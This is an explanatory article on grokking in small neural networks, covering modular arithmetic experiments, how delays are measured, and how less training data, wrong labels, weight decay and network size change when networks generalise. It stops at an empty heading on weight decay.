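# How label noise and reduced training data affect grokking in small neural networks

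## What is grokking, and how is it measured?

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples early but answers unseen examples correctly only much later. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights little by little until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Ordinarily, accuracy on new examples rises along with accuracy on the training examples. In a grokking run, the network gets every training example right but for a long stretch does no better than guessing on unseen ones. Then accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%, although nobody has changed the data or the training method. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, based on work done at OpenAI, and took the name from a verb that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for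 complete understanding.

Most grokking experiments use small networks and small arithmetic problems, because researchers can list every possible question, train the network on some of them and test it on the rest.

### Filling in a table

The standard problem is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, usually a prime. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With p = 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4, so the whole problem fits in a table of 25 sums.

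| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | ? |
| **a = 1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **a = 2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **a = 3** | 3 | ? | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **a = 4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

The 15 visible cells form the training set, and the ten question marks form the test set, which many papers call the validation set. The data fraction, α, is the share of all possible equations used for training, here 15/25 or 0.6. Researchers normally pick the training cells at random. Power and colleagues compare filling in the blanks to solving a Sudoku.

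A person would fill in the blanks by adding, but the network starts without knowing how to add. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks 3 as closer to 4 than to 0. The network has to learn any notion of order from the pattern of the equations. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo p are therefore the same problem for such a network, since a suitable renaming of the symbols turns one table into the other.

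A network can fit the 15 visible cells perfectly by memorising a list of their answers, which is useless for the blanks, or by learning the rule, which fills all 25 cells. The training examples alone do not determine which solution it learns. In a grokking run, the network learns something like the memorised list before it learns the rule.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network answers correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for the held-out examples. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20% in the small table and about 1% when p = 97. Loss is a finer measure that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct answer, so it can keep falling, and the weights can keep changing, after accuracy has reached 100%. An optimisation step is one small adjustment of the weights to reduce the loss on a batch of training examples, and an epoch is one pass through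 the whole training set. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on others.

Many grokking experiments depend on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. A weight stays large only if updates from the training examples keep counteracting the shrinkage, so the rule favours solutions with small weights. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand models with varied settings on another toy problem, deciding whether the first three digits of a 30-digit binary string contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the models stayed overfitted. With more, they generalised after memorising, and with more still, training and test loss fell together. With too much, the models learned nothing.

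### The first experiment

Power and colleagues used a small transformer, the kind of network that underlies large language models. It had two layers, four attention heads, a width of 128 (the number of values that represent each symbol inside the network) and about 400,000 parameters, excluding those that encode the symbols. They fed in each equation as five symbols, such as "a", "+", "b", "=" and "c", and calculated loss and accuracy only on the answer. They set p to 97 and tried about a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations.

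Their best-known run used modular division. Dividing x by y modulo p means finding the number that gives x modulo p when multiplied by y. For example, 3 divided by 2 modulo 5 is 4, because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. For p = 97, excluding division by zero leaves 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and half of them went into the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy showed very little sign of improvement until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so a researcher who stopped at step 50,000 would have seen what looked like worsening overfitting.

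The size of this gap depends partly on the training setup. For most of their experiments, Power and colleagues used AdamW, a common training algorithm that includes weight decay, and stopped after 100,000 steps. For the division run, they used Adam without weight decay and allowed 1,000,000 steps, which they say was to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They also found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to training that they tried. The division run therefore shows that a thousandfold gap is possible, but it is weak evidence of how long a typical run takes.

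Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, give a more typical figure. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, with strong weight decay, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs. When they examined how the network worked, they found that it had learned to place the numbers on circles. Each number corresponds to an angle, adding two numbers corresponds to adding two angles, and a total that passes the starting point wraps around, as remainders do. The network used five such circles, and the numbers went round each at a different rate. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five components and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95%, which is good evidence that the network relied on the circles and little else. The circles formed gradually, well before test accuracy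 jumped. Memorisation took about 1,400 epochs, the circular mechanism grew over the next 8,000 while test loss stayed flat, and test loss dropped only as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

### Measuring the delay

Comparing runs requires numbers, and four of them recur below.

- **Memorisation time** is the training step at which training accuracy first reaches a set level, usually 99%.
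- **Generalisation time** is the step at which accuracy on unseen examples first reaches a set level.
- **Delay** is generalisation time minus memorisation time.
- **Training budget** is the number of steps after which the experiment stops, whether or not the network has generalised.

In the division run memorisation time was under 1,000 steps, generalisation time close to 1,000,000 and the delay therefore nearly 1,000,000 too.

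Researchers use different accuracy thresholds to identify grokking. Power and colleagues use 99% for both training and validation accuracy. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, require 99% on the training set and 98% on the validation set. They chose the lower figure because some of their runs stayed just above 98% for many epochs before matching training accuracy, and they did not want to count those runs as grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires training accuracy to reach 100% and test accuracy to first pass 95% at least 500 epochs later. A run with a delay of 300 epochs would count as grokking for Song and Ye but not under that definition.

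*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines delay as generalisation time divided by memorisation time, rather than as the difference between them. The two measures can disagree when both times change. A network that memorises at step 100 and generalises at step 10,000 has a ratio of 100, and so does one that memorises at step 1,000 and generalises at step 100,000, but the difference is ten times as large for the second network. Steps and epochs also need care, because the number of steps in an epoch varies between studies. At Power and colleagues' usual batch size of 512, one pass through half the division table takes about nine steps, whereas Nanda and colleagues use the entire training set at every step, so each step is one epoch.

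Song and Ye also use a "memorisation timescale", which differs from the memorisation time defined above. It is the time a network needs to fit an equally large set of random labels in a separate experiment. Random labels have no rule to find, so this measures the speed of memorising alone. Memorisation time is measured in the run being studied, where the network may already be learning some of the rule.

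### When a run does not grok

A run can lack grokking for opposite reasons: the network may generalise without a delay, or it may not generalise at all.

The first outcome is common when data are plentiful. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 1,882 of the 9,409 sums modulo 97, a fifth of the table, because models given larger fractions generalise without the characteristic delay. Nanda and colleagues also saw the gap between training and test loss disappear once the training set was large enough. In Song and Ye's experiments on modular division, small transformers generalised immediately, even when their estimated storage capacity exceeded what memorising the training set required, and only larger ones consistently showed a delay. The coding of the numbers also matters. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) replaced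 the separate symbols with random 14-digit binary codes, which made the examples harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy then rose together.

The second outcome is harder to interpret, because an experiment only covers what happened before it ended. If Power and colleagues had stopped the division run at their usual 100,000 steps, they would have recorded near-perfect training accuracy, validation accuracy barely above chance, and no grokking. So they report only that one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, did not lead to generalisation "within the allowed optimization budget", even with 95% of the table in training. The network might be unable to learn the rule, or it might have needed more time.

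Counts of successful runs have the same uncertainty. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), 177 of 1,000 runs on one task ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%. Only 105 also had a long enough plateau and a sharp enough rise to meet the study's full criteria. Training for longer might have raised the first number, and looser criteria would have raised the second, with no change in how the networks behave.

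Runs that do not generalise within the training budget also complicate averages. Their generalisation times are right-censored, meaning that they are known only to exceed the budget. Song and Ye exclude runs that fail to reach the threshold in time when they average learning times. This convention is reasonable, but it removes the slowest runs, so the average is too low, especially where failures are most frequent. Any experiment that makes the task progressively harder will have this bias.

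Longer training does not always lead to grokking, however. Prieto and colleagues describe how training without weight decay can stop altogether. Once the network answers every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its output scores, without changing any answers. Eventually the correct answer's score is so much larger than the others that their contribution to the loss calculation is rounded away. In the usual 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, the correct answers no longer produce any adjustment to the weights, and generalisation stops. Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the sums modulo 113 without weight decay, and test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one less prone to this rounding,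 the same network grokked.

Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a general name for methods that discourage overfitting), yet the division run of 2022 used no weight decay. Prieto and colleagues' finding may help explain this difference. They found that the arithmetic breaks down earlier when the training set is smaller, so a network with enough data can generalise before that point. The division run used half the table and Nanda and colleagues used 30%, which fits this explanation, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

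### Fewer examples and false examples

The number of training examples is an imperfect measure of how much information a network has about the rule. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so seeing 4 + 1 in training is a strong clue to a held-out 1 + 4. When a random half of the addition table is in the training set, at least one of the two orders appears there for about three quarters of all pairs. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, removed this advantage by always placing both orders on the same side of the split, so that only half of the pairs appeared in training in either order. The training set still held half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97, and they used the same network and training settings that had produced grokking with a random split. Validation accuracy stayed low across ten repetitions, although longer training might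 have raised it. Grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

Researchers can make a training set less informative by removing examples or by replacing some of the answers with wrong ones. Removing examples lowers α, and Power and colleagues found that this steeply increases the training needed before the network generalises. They also tested wrong answers in a short supplementary experiment. The share of training examples with replaced answers is the corruption fraction, ξ. The test set keeps its true answers in both cases.

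In the small table, removing three of the 15 visible cells leaves 12 true equations and lowers α from 0.6 to 0.48. Giving three of the 15 a wrong answer, such as 2 + 2 = 1, also leaves 12 true equations, but α stays at 0.6 and ξ is 0.2. The clean fraction, α(1 − ξ), is the share of the whole table that is in training with its true label, and it is 0.48 in both cases. The rule of addition still agrees with every training example when cells are removed, but it contradicts three of them when labels are wrong. A network that follows the rule everywhere can then reach a training accuracy of only 80%. To reach 100%, it has to store three exceptions to the rule, which it still needs to fill in the blank cells.

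## How much longer does grokking take when there is less training data?

Removing training examples delays generalisation most when a network has barely enough data to learn the rule. Taking away a few percent of the table can then make generalisation take several times as long, an increase that Power and colleagues measured in 2022. The same cut makes little difference when the network has plenty of data.

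Power and colleagues trained their usual two-layer transformer to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call this system the group S5, and its table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells. The order of the two rearrangements usually matters, so knowing the answer for one order helps less with predicting the other than it does in addition. The team raised the limit on training from 100,000 to 500,000 steps. For each training set size, they ran seven random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run) and took the median step at which validation accuracy first reached 99%.

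When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing each percentage point, or 144 equations, raised that median by 40–50%. These increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by between 1.4⁵ (about 5.4) and 1.5⁵ (about 7.6). A network that needed 50,000 steps at 30% would need roughly 270,000 to 380,000 at 25%, although its training set would be only a sixth smaller. The increase in epochs is larger, about 6.5 to 9.1 times, because each pass through the smaller set takes fewer steps.

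Memorisation did not take longer with less training data. Training accuracy reached 99% after 1,000 to 10,000 steps at every training-set size, and generally sooner with fewer examples, so all the extra time came between memorisation and generalisation. Final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training-set sizes. Power and colleagues contrast this with ordinary supervised learning, where a smaller training set usually lowers final accuracy.

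Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential rise on every task that their networks could learn, but the percentage of training data at which the rise became steep varied by task. Symmetric operations, such as x + y and x² + y², tended to need a smaller share of the table than closely related operations in which order matters, such as x − y. Power and colleagues suggest that a transformer can easily learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the positions of the symbols.

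### Where the curve flattens

A rate of 40–50% per point cannot hold for long as data are added, and the curve must level off before the training fraction reaches 50%. Suppose a network needed the full budget of 500,000 steps at 30%. If each further point divided the time by 1.4, the lower of the two rates, the network would generalise after about 600 steps at 50%, before any of the S5 networks had memorised their training sets.

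Two later experiments show it levelling off. In *ILDR*, a paper about an early-warning signal for grokking, Golwala (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 with four data fractions. Golwala checked accuracy on unseen examples every 100 steps, and the times below are the first checks at which it exceeded 95%. The last column gives the average change per percentage point over the ten points of data removed since the row above.

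| Data fraction (α) | Generalisation time (steps) | Average change per point removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,100 | – |
| 0.4 | 3,000 | −0.3% |
| 0.3 | 3,800 | +2.4% |
| 0.2 | 15,800 | +15% |

Nearly all the slowdown occurs as the fraction of data used for training falls from 0.3 to 0.2, where the time to grok roughly quadruples. Over this range, the time increases by an average of 15% for each percentage point of data removed, though the increase is probably smaller near 0.3 and larger near 0.2.

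Each row comes from a single seed, so the smaller differences mean little. When Golwala trained eight networks on modular multiplication at a data fraction of 0.3, their generalisation times ranged from 4,200 to 5,900 steps. The gap between 3,000 and 3,100 is well within that spread, and the gap between 3,000 and 3,800 may be too, but the jump to 15,800 exceeds it. The table's figure of 3,800 steps at 0.3 is below all eight of those times. Golwala does not name the operation used for the table, so the cause could be a different operation or more random variation than the eight seeds captured.

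Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found a similar pattern in addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on randomly chosen subsets of 9,576 sums, using the whole subset at every step, and tested it on the other 3,193. With 1,000 or 1,500 training sums, test accuracy did not reach 50%. At the critical data size, their term for the smallest set that leads to generalisation, the network needed about 3,500 steps to answer the test sums correctly. Their example of a clear delay used 2,000 sums, about 16% of the full table. With larger sets, generalisation time fell to about 500 steps, while memorisation took no more than about 500 steps at any size, so the delay shrank from about 3,000 steps to almost nothing. The main text does not give the number of seeds, so the exact position of the peak is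 uncertain, but the sevenfold fall in generalisation time is large compared with the variation between Golwala's seeds.

Researchers have described the curve with different formulas. Power and colleagues describe an exponential law, in which removing a fixed number of examples always multiplies the grokking time by the same factor. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) also reports an exponential law, from addition modulo 139 with a reduced network. It relates the grokking time to Eyring's formula from chemistry, in which the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the height of an energy barrier.

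*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) instead fits a power law to addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with generalisation time proportional to D⁻²·⁰⁴, where D is a measure of the data. If D is proportional to the size of the training set, halving the set multiplies the time by about four, whatever its starting size. Going from 30% to 25% would then add only 45% to the time, far less than the five- to eightfold rise in S5. The tasks differ, but a single power law fitted over a wide range also averages steep and flat parts of the curve, so it predicts poorly near the critical size. The fit is more useful for comparing the effect of data with other influences. By the same formula, doubling the weight decay shortens generalisation time by about 36%, and doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, shortens it by about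 29%.

### Why the delay disappears when data are plentiful

As the training set grows, the network takes much less time to generalise but about as long to memorise the training data, until training and test accuracy rise together. Zhu and colleagues call this the data surplus regime. Test accuracy no longer lags behind training accuracy, so there is no grokking in the sense of a delay, but the network generalises sooner than in any run with grokking.

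An experiment by So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, helps explain how the curves merge. Their main task comes from a method for lining up two DNA sequences, known as Needleman–Wunsch alignment. The network receives two five-letter strings made from A, C, G and T and has to write out a 6 × 6 table of scores. Each inner cell holds the largest of three numbers:

- the score diagonally up and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters for that cell match or minus 4 if they differ
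- the score above, minus 5
- the score to the left, minus 5.

An answer counts as correct only if all 36 entries are right.

To separate learning the rule from memorising, So and colleagues attached four random binary digits to each answer and kept them fixed throughout training. The network could work out the table from the rule, but it could only memorise the digits. With a small training set, training accuracy on the tables and on the digits rose over similar periods and validation accuracy stayed low, as expected if the network was memorising both. With a larger set, the network fitted the 36-entry tables before the four digits. When training accuracy on the tables began to rise, it was roughly equal to validation accuracy plus training accuracy on the digits. This is consistent with the network getting some training tables right from a partly learned rule and others by memorising them.

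Training accuracy therefore measures different things in small and large training sets. In a small set, it can reach 99% by memorisation alone, long before the network has learned the rule. In a large set, the network fits the examples faster by learning the rule than by memorising them one by one, so it doesn't go through a long period of fitting them without the rule. Over one range of sizes, So and colleagues found that adding examples made the training set quicker to fit, because a partial rule covered many examples at once. For large sets, "memorisation time" is therefore a misleading name for the step at which training accuracy reaches its threshold.

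Golwala's further evidence is weaker than it first appears. The proposed warning signal compares the distance inside the network between groups of examples with different answers to the spread of examples within each group. It rose 3,400 steps before generalisation at a data fraction of 0.2 and 500 steps before it at 0.3, but gave no advance warning at 0.4 or 0.5. Golwala concludes that the internal reorganisation and generalisation become almost simultaneous when data are abundant. But the signal needs a baseline, which Golwala takes at step 3,000, and the networks trained on those larger fractions generalised at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so the signal had almost no chance to give a warning.

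### Can more data slow generalisation down?

In the alignment task, So and colleagues found that generalisation was fastest at an intermediate training-set size, which they call a sweet spot. They trained transformers with three to six layers on 200 to 100,000 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of strings, with five seeds for each size and a budget of 50,000 steps. Up to the sweet spot, more examples led to earlier generalisation and a shorter delay. Beyond it, training and validation accuracy stayed close together, but both took more steps to reach the same level. The best size changed with network depth and batch size, but the slowdown at larger sizes remained.

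This slowdown is measured in training steps. Each step used 160 examples, so one epoch, or full pass through the data, takes about 31 steps with 5,000 examples and 625 with 100,000. Larger training sets also needed fewer epochs, as usual. The averages exclude censored runs, which had not grokked when training ended, so they understate the grokking time for dataset sizes with many such runs.

Larger training sets do not slow generalisation in every task. When So and colleagues trained networks to multiply three-digit numbers directly, the networks generalised faster with more data until the speed levelled off. When the networks also had to write out the intermediate products, larger training sets slowed generalisation.

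To find out why tasks differ, So and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The network was given a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows. As the training set grew, generalisation time fell and then levelled off under Rule 110, but fell and then rose under Rule 90. Under Rule 150, the networks rarely generalised within the budget.

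Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 when its left and right neighbours differ, and to 0 otherwise. When 0s and 1s are equally common, knowing only one neighbour therefore doesn't help predict the result. In a small random sample, however, one neighbour will match the result slightly more often than not by chance. So and colleagues propose that these accidental patterns give the network a starting point for learning the full rule. The patterns weaken as the sample grows, which would explain why grokking takes longer with larger training sets.

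They tested this in two ways. First, they trained networks only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones, which makes single neighbours informative. At larger sizes, these networks generalised to ordinary rows in substantially fewer steps than networks trained on ordinary rows. Second, they built two training sets of 2,000 examples with identical answers, but balanced one of them so that no single neighbour helped predict the first new row. Networks took longer on average to fit the balanced set. Both results support the explanation for Rule 90, although each change also altered other properties of the rows. The cause could be different in the alignment task, where So and colleagues did not measure such patterns.

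The modular arithmetic results above show no comparable slowdown. Zhu and colleagues' generalisation times fell towards memorisation time, and a difference of 100 steps in Golwala's table is too small to count as one. The modular arithmetic evidence so far fits a steep fall in generalisation time followed by a plateau.

### How the size of the network changes the delay

The same amount of data can produce a delay in a large network and none in a small one. Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly networks generalise with how quickly they memorise, which they measure as the time needed to fit random labels. Larger networks did both faster, but memorisation time fell more steeply with size, so only large networks memorised before they had learned the rule.

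The two times crossed close to the network size at which all ten seeds began to show a delay. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, with half the table in training, the rank correlation between these two sizes was 0.988, where 1 means that they put the primes in exactly the same order. The sizes themselves matched less closely, since delays in all ten seeds typically began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing predicted. Song and Ye count even a delay of a single epoch, so many of these cases are very different from the 2022 division run.

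With fewer training examples, a network memorises faster but learns the rule more slowly, so the gap between the two widens. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, and they calculate f, the share of that capacity that a set of random labels would fill. Fitting the labels then takes about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs. For a network of 200,000 parameters and half the division table modulo 113, f is about 0.28 and the formula gives roughly 260 epochs. With a quarter of the table, f is half as large and the time drops to about 56 epochs. Memorisation times also fell with less data in the S5 experiment.

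A larger prime has the opposite effect, because half of a larger table contains more equations. Song and Ye extended their fitted curves to predict that no size of network would show consistent delays at a data fraction of 0.5 for primes above about 168. The prediction was roughly right. Five networks still had consistent delays at primes of 173, 181 and 191, but no tested network did at 193, 197 or 199. The estimate of 168 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193. The fit for memorisation used 674 runs and left out 966 that had not reached the threshold in time, so it describes only the faster runs.

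Song and Ye then lowered the data fraction for the prime 197, using five seeds for each network size. Consistent delays returned, and they began in smaller networks with less data: at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. This is good evidence that the delays were absent at 50% because of the amount of data, not the prime itself.

Song and Ye also ran a broader sweep, covering data fractions from 0.3 to 0.7 at five smaller primes with four seeds each. They could locate both the crossing point and the start of consistent delays in only 14 of the 25 combinations of prime and data fraction. They excluded a combination if the two times did not cross within the measured range, or if unfinished runs left it unclear whether a smaller network would have shown a delay in every seed. The 14 include all ten combinations at fractions of 0.3 and 0.4, but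 only four of the 15 at 0.5 and above. The evidence linking the race to the delay is therefore much stronger when training data are scarce.

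## Why does grokking stop below a certain amount of data?

When the training set is very small, a network can memorise it with smaller weights than the rule would need, so weight decay no longer favours the rule. Networks also fail on somewhat larger sets, because training from a random start may not find the rule in time even when weight decay favours it. The critical data size is the number of training examples below which a given network and training method do not generalise. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with addition modulo 113, it was between 1,500 and 2,000 sums, but any such figure depends on the training budget.

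### Too few equations to fix the pattern

One explanation is that a small training set does not contain enough information to determine how the numbers relate to each other. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) develops this idea with a simplified network that represents each number by an embedding, a set of adjustable values. To compute a + b, the network adds the embeddings E(a) and E(b) and passes the total to a decoder, a small network that converts totals into answers. The task is ordinary (non-modular) addition, and a + b and b + a count as one sum.

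Suppose the training set contains two sums with the same answer, a + b = c + d, and the network gets both right. If the decoder never gives the same answer for two different embedding sums, then E(a) + E(b) must equal E(c) + E(d). The four embeddings therefore form a parallelogram, with a and b at opposite corners.

A small example shows how these constraints lead to generalisation. Suppose a network adds the numbers 0 to 3, each embedding E(n) is a single position on a line, and the training examples are 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3, 1 + 2 and 1 + 3. Since 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, E(1) must be halfway between E(0) and E(2). Since 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, E(3) must equal E(1) + E(2) − E(0). The starting point and spacing of the line are arbitrary, so we can set E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, which gives E(2) = 2 and E(3) = 3. Although 2 + 2 is not in the training data, its embeddings add up to 4, the same total as for 1 + 3,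 so the decoder gives the right answer.

If the training set no longer includes 0 + 3, nothing fixes the position of 3, and it could be at 7, for instance.

| Sum | Correct answer | Total with 0 + 3 in training | Possible total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 + 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The network can still fit its four remaining training sums if the decoder learns to map a total of 8 to the answer 4. But the unseen sums 0 + 3 and 2 + 2 give totals of 7 and 4, which the decoder hasn't been trained on. Adding 2 + 2 to the training set would solve the problem, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2 also fixes the position of 3. Adding 0 + 0 would not, because no other sum has the same answer. Success therefore depends on which sums are in the training set as well as how many, and for randomly chosen training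 sets it becomes likely over a range of sizes.

Liu and colleagues calculated this range for the numbers 0 to 9, which have 55 different sums. The probability that a random training set fixes the whole line rose sharply when the set contained around 40% of the sums, or 22. When they trained real networks, the number of steps needed to form the line also changed sharply at about 40%. For permutations of three objects, where the order of combining them matters, a similar change came at about 50%. Inferring a new equation there takes three matching pairs of equations, compared with two for addition.

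The same theory explains why generalisation slows down before it stops. Liu and colleagues measured the error in each constraint as |E(a) + E(b) − E(c) − E(d)|², averaged these errors over the training set, and let the embeddings move to reduce the average. Any distortion of the line is a mixture of patterns, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate. The time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the slowest of these rates. (This excludes shifting or stretching the whole line, which leaves every constraint satisfied.) With fewer sums, λ is smaller on average and generalisation takes longer. If the sums leave a number free to move, as with 3 above, λ is zero and the line never forms. Trained networks followed the predicted trend, although their times did not match the predictions closely.

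A network can fail even when it has enough equations. Liu and colleagues found that trained networks usually formed fewer parallelograms than their training data implied. When the numbers were 0 to 3 and the training sums were enough to determine the line, some networks still learned other arrangements, especially when the decoder learned faster than the embeddings.

For modular addition, determining the rule probably takes far fewer examples than a network needs to learn it. As a rough count for p = 113, suppose each number and each answer has a position on a circle, which gives 226 unknown positions. One is arbitrary, and each training sum gives one equation, so about 225 well-chosen sums could fix the rest. That is less than 2% of the table. A random selection would need more, because some of its equations would be redundant, but Zhu and colleagues' networks failed with 1,500. Much of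 the observed limit must therefore have a cause other than missing information.

### The cost of memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the limit to the size of the weights that each solution needs. They call a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers a "circuit". A network can contain one circuit that memorises the training examples and another that follows the rule, and both can answer every training example correctly. Larger weights reduce the loss by raising the correct answers' scores, while weight decay shrinks the weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights, and training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

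Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit needs extra weight to store each new example, while the rule needs none because it already gives the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule needs 100 units of weight and memorising needs 0.1 units per example. Memorising then needs less weight than the rule below 1,000 examples and more above. The critical data size is the point where the two need equal weight.

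Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on sums modulo 113 to measure separately how large the weights must be for memorising and for following the rule. They gave some networks random labels, so these could only memorise. They trained others on large sets of correct sums and kept only the networks in which the circular mechanism supplied more than 95% of the output. To reach the same output score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the rule-following networks did not. The required weight size varied considerably between random seeds, so the critical training-set size should vary between runs too. Random labels may also overstate the weight size needed to memorise real sums, since a network that has stored the answer to 4 + 1 could reuse part of what it stored for 1 + 4.

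### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If training favors whichever solution needs smaller weights, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when trained further on a small enough set. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the whole addition table modulo 113, then on only part of it. They used seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but with the smallest sets test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero, which they call ungrokking.

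Varma and colleagues removed training examples without adding a new task, unlike in the common case where a network forgets an old task while learning a new one. Test accuracy changed sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, as they had predicted. They repeated the experiment on nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and test accuracy dropped in many cases, often to nearly zero. Missing information cannot easily explain the drop, because the correct arrangement of numbers still fits every remaining example. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the embeddings would therefore not change.

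Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might learn a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures in 200 runs from random starting weights, with ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six runs generalised late and only partially, which they call semi-grokking. One ended with a test accuracy of 83%.

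Partial accuracy may often be temporary. One network trained on 1,532 sums, 12% of the table, stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs. It then reached 100% at around epoch 18 million, when the total size of its weights suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule. They also expect that, with more training, many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully and some of the runs that never generalised would have done so at least partially.

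Varma and colleagues also found that the critical size depends on where training starts. A network with random starting weights reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 sums, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. This is a rough comparison of a few runs, and the network with 1,532 sums eventually did better from a random start. But in the ungrokking experiments, networks that began with the rule always finished with a lower training loss than networks that began with random weights, so training from scratch had failed to find a better solution that was available. They conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

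### Fixed and learned features

A third approach, in *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024), calculates how the data requirement grows with p for networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer computes features, which are intermediate values that the network combines into an answer. Early in training, the weights change so little that the features stay close to their random starting form. During this period, the network behaves like a kernel method, which answers a new question by comparing it with the training examples, using a measure of similarity fixed in advance.

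Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a method that uses fixed features and treats all symbols alike needs at least a constant fraction of the p² equations, however large p is. Below that fraction, its expected squared error is at least half that of a method that always outputs zero. Shuffling the names of the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers scrambles the addition table, but such a method does equally well on the original and scrambled tables. Its features would therefore have to suit every scrambled table at once, which no fixed set of features can do with few examples. A network that changes its features can adapt them to the table it is learning.

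With learned features, about p^(5/3) equations are enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This result applies to networks that fit all their training examples with a large margin relative to their largest weight, where the margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the next highest score. As a share of the full table of p^2 equations, p^(5/3) falls from 21% at p = 113 to 12% at p = 613. Because the constants are unknown, these percentages show how the requirement changes with p but do not predict the critical size.

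Neither result fully explains why grokking stops. The result for fixed features concerns squared error, but a network with a large squared error can still rank the correct answer first every time. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether accuracy has the same limit. The result for learned features shows that a certain amount of data is enough if training finds a suitable solution, but it does not show that networks must fail with less.

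The experimental support for the exponent is also limited. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks at six primes from 113 to 613, on training sets of 2p^1.5 to 2p^(5/3) equations, and report that the results support p^(5/3). But over that range of primes, p^(5/3) grows only about a third more than p^1.5, so the experiment can barely distinguish the two.

The evidence is better for the switch from fixed to learned features. Mohamadi and colleagues tracked the network's similarity measure during training and found that it hardly changed until the network had fitted the training set, then changed greatly. They saw the same pattern in a one-layer transformer. When they started with much smaller weights, the network had to change its features before it could fit the examples. The gap between training and test accuracy then disappeared, but the network took longer to generalise.

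### How weight decay moves the threshold

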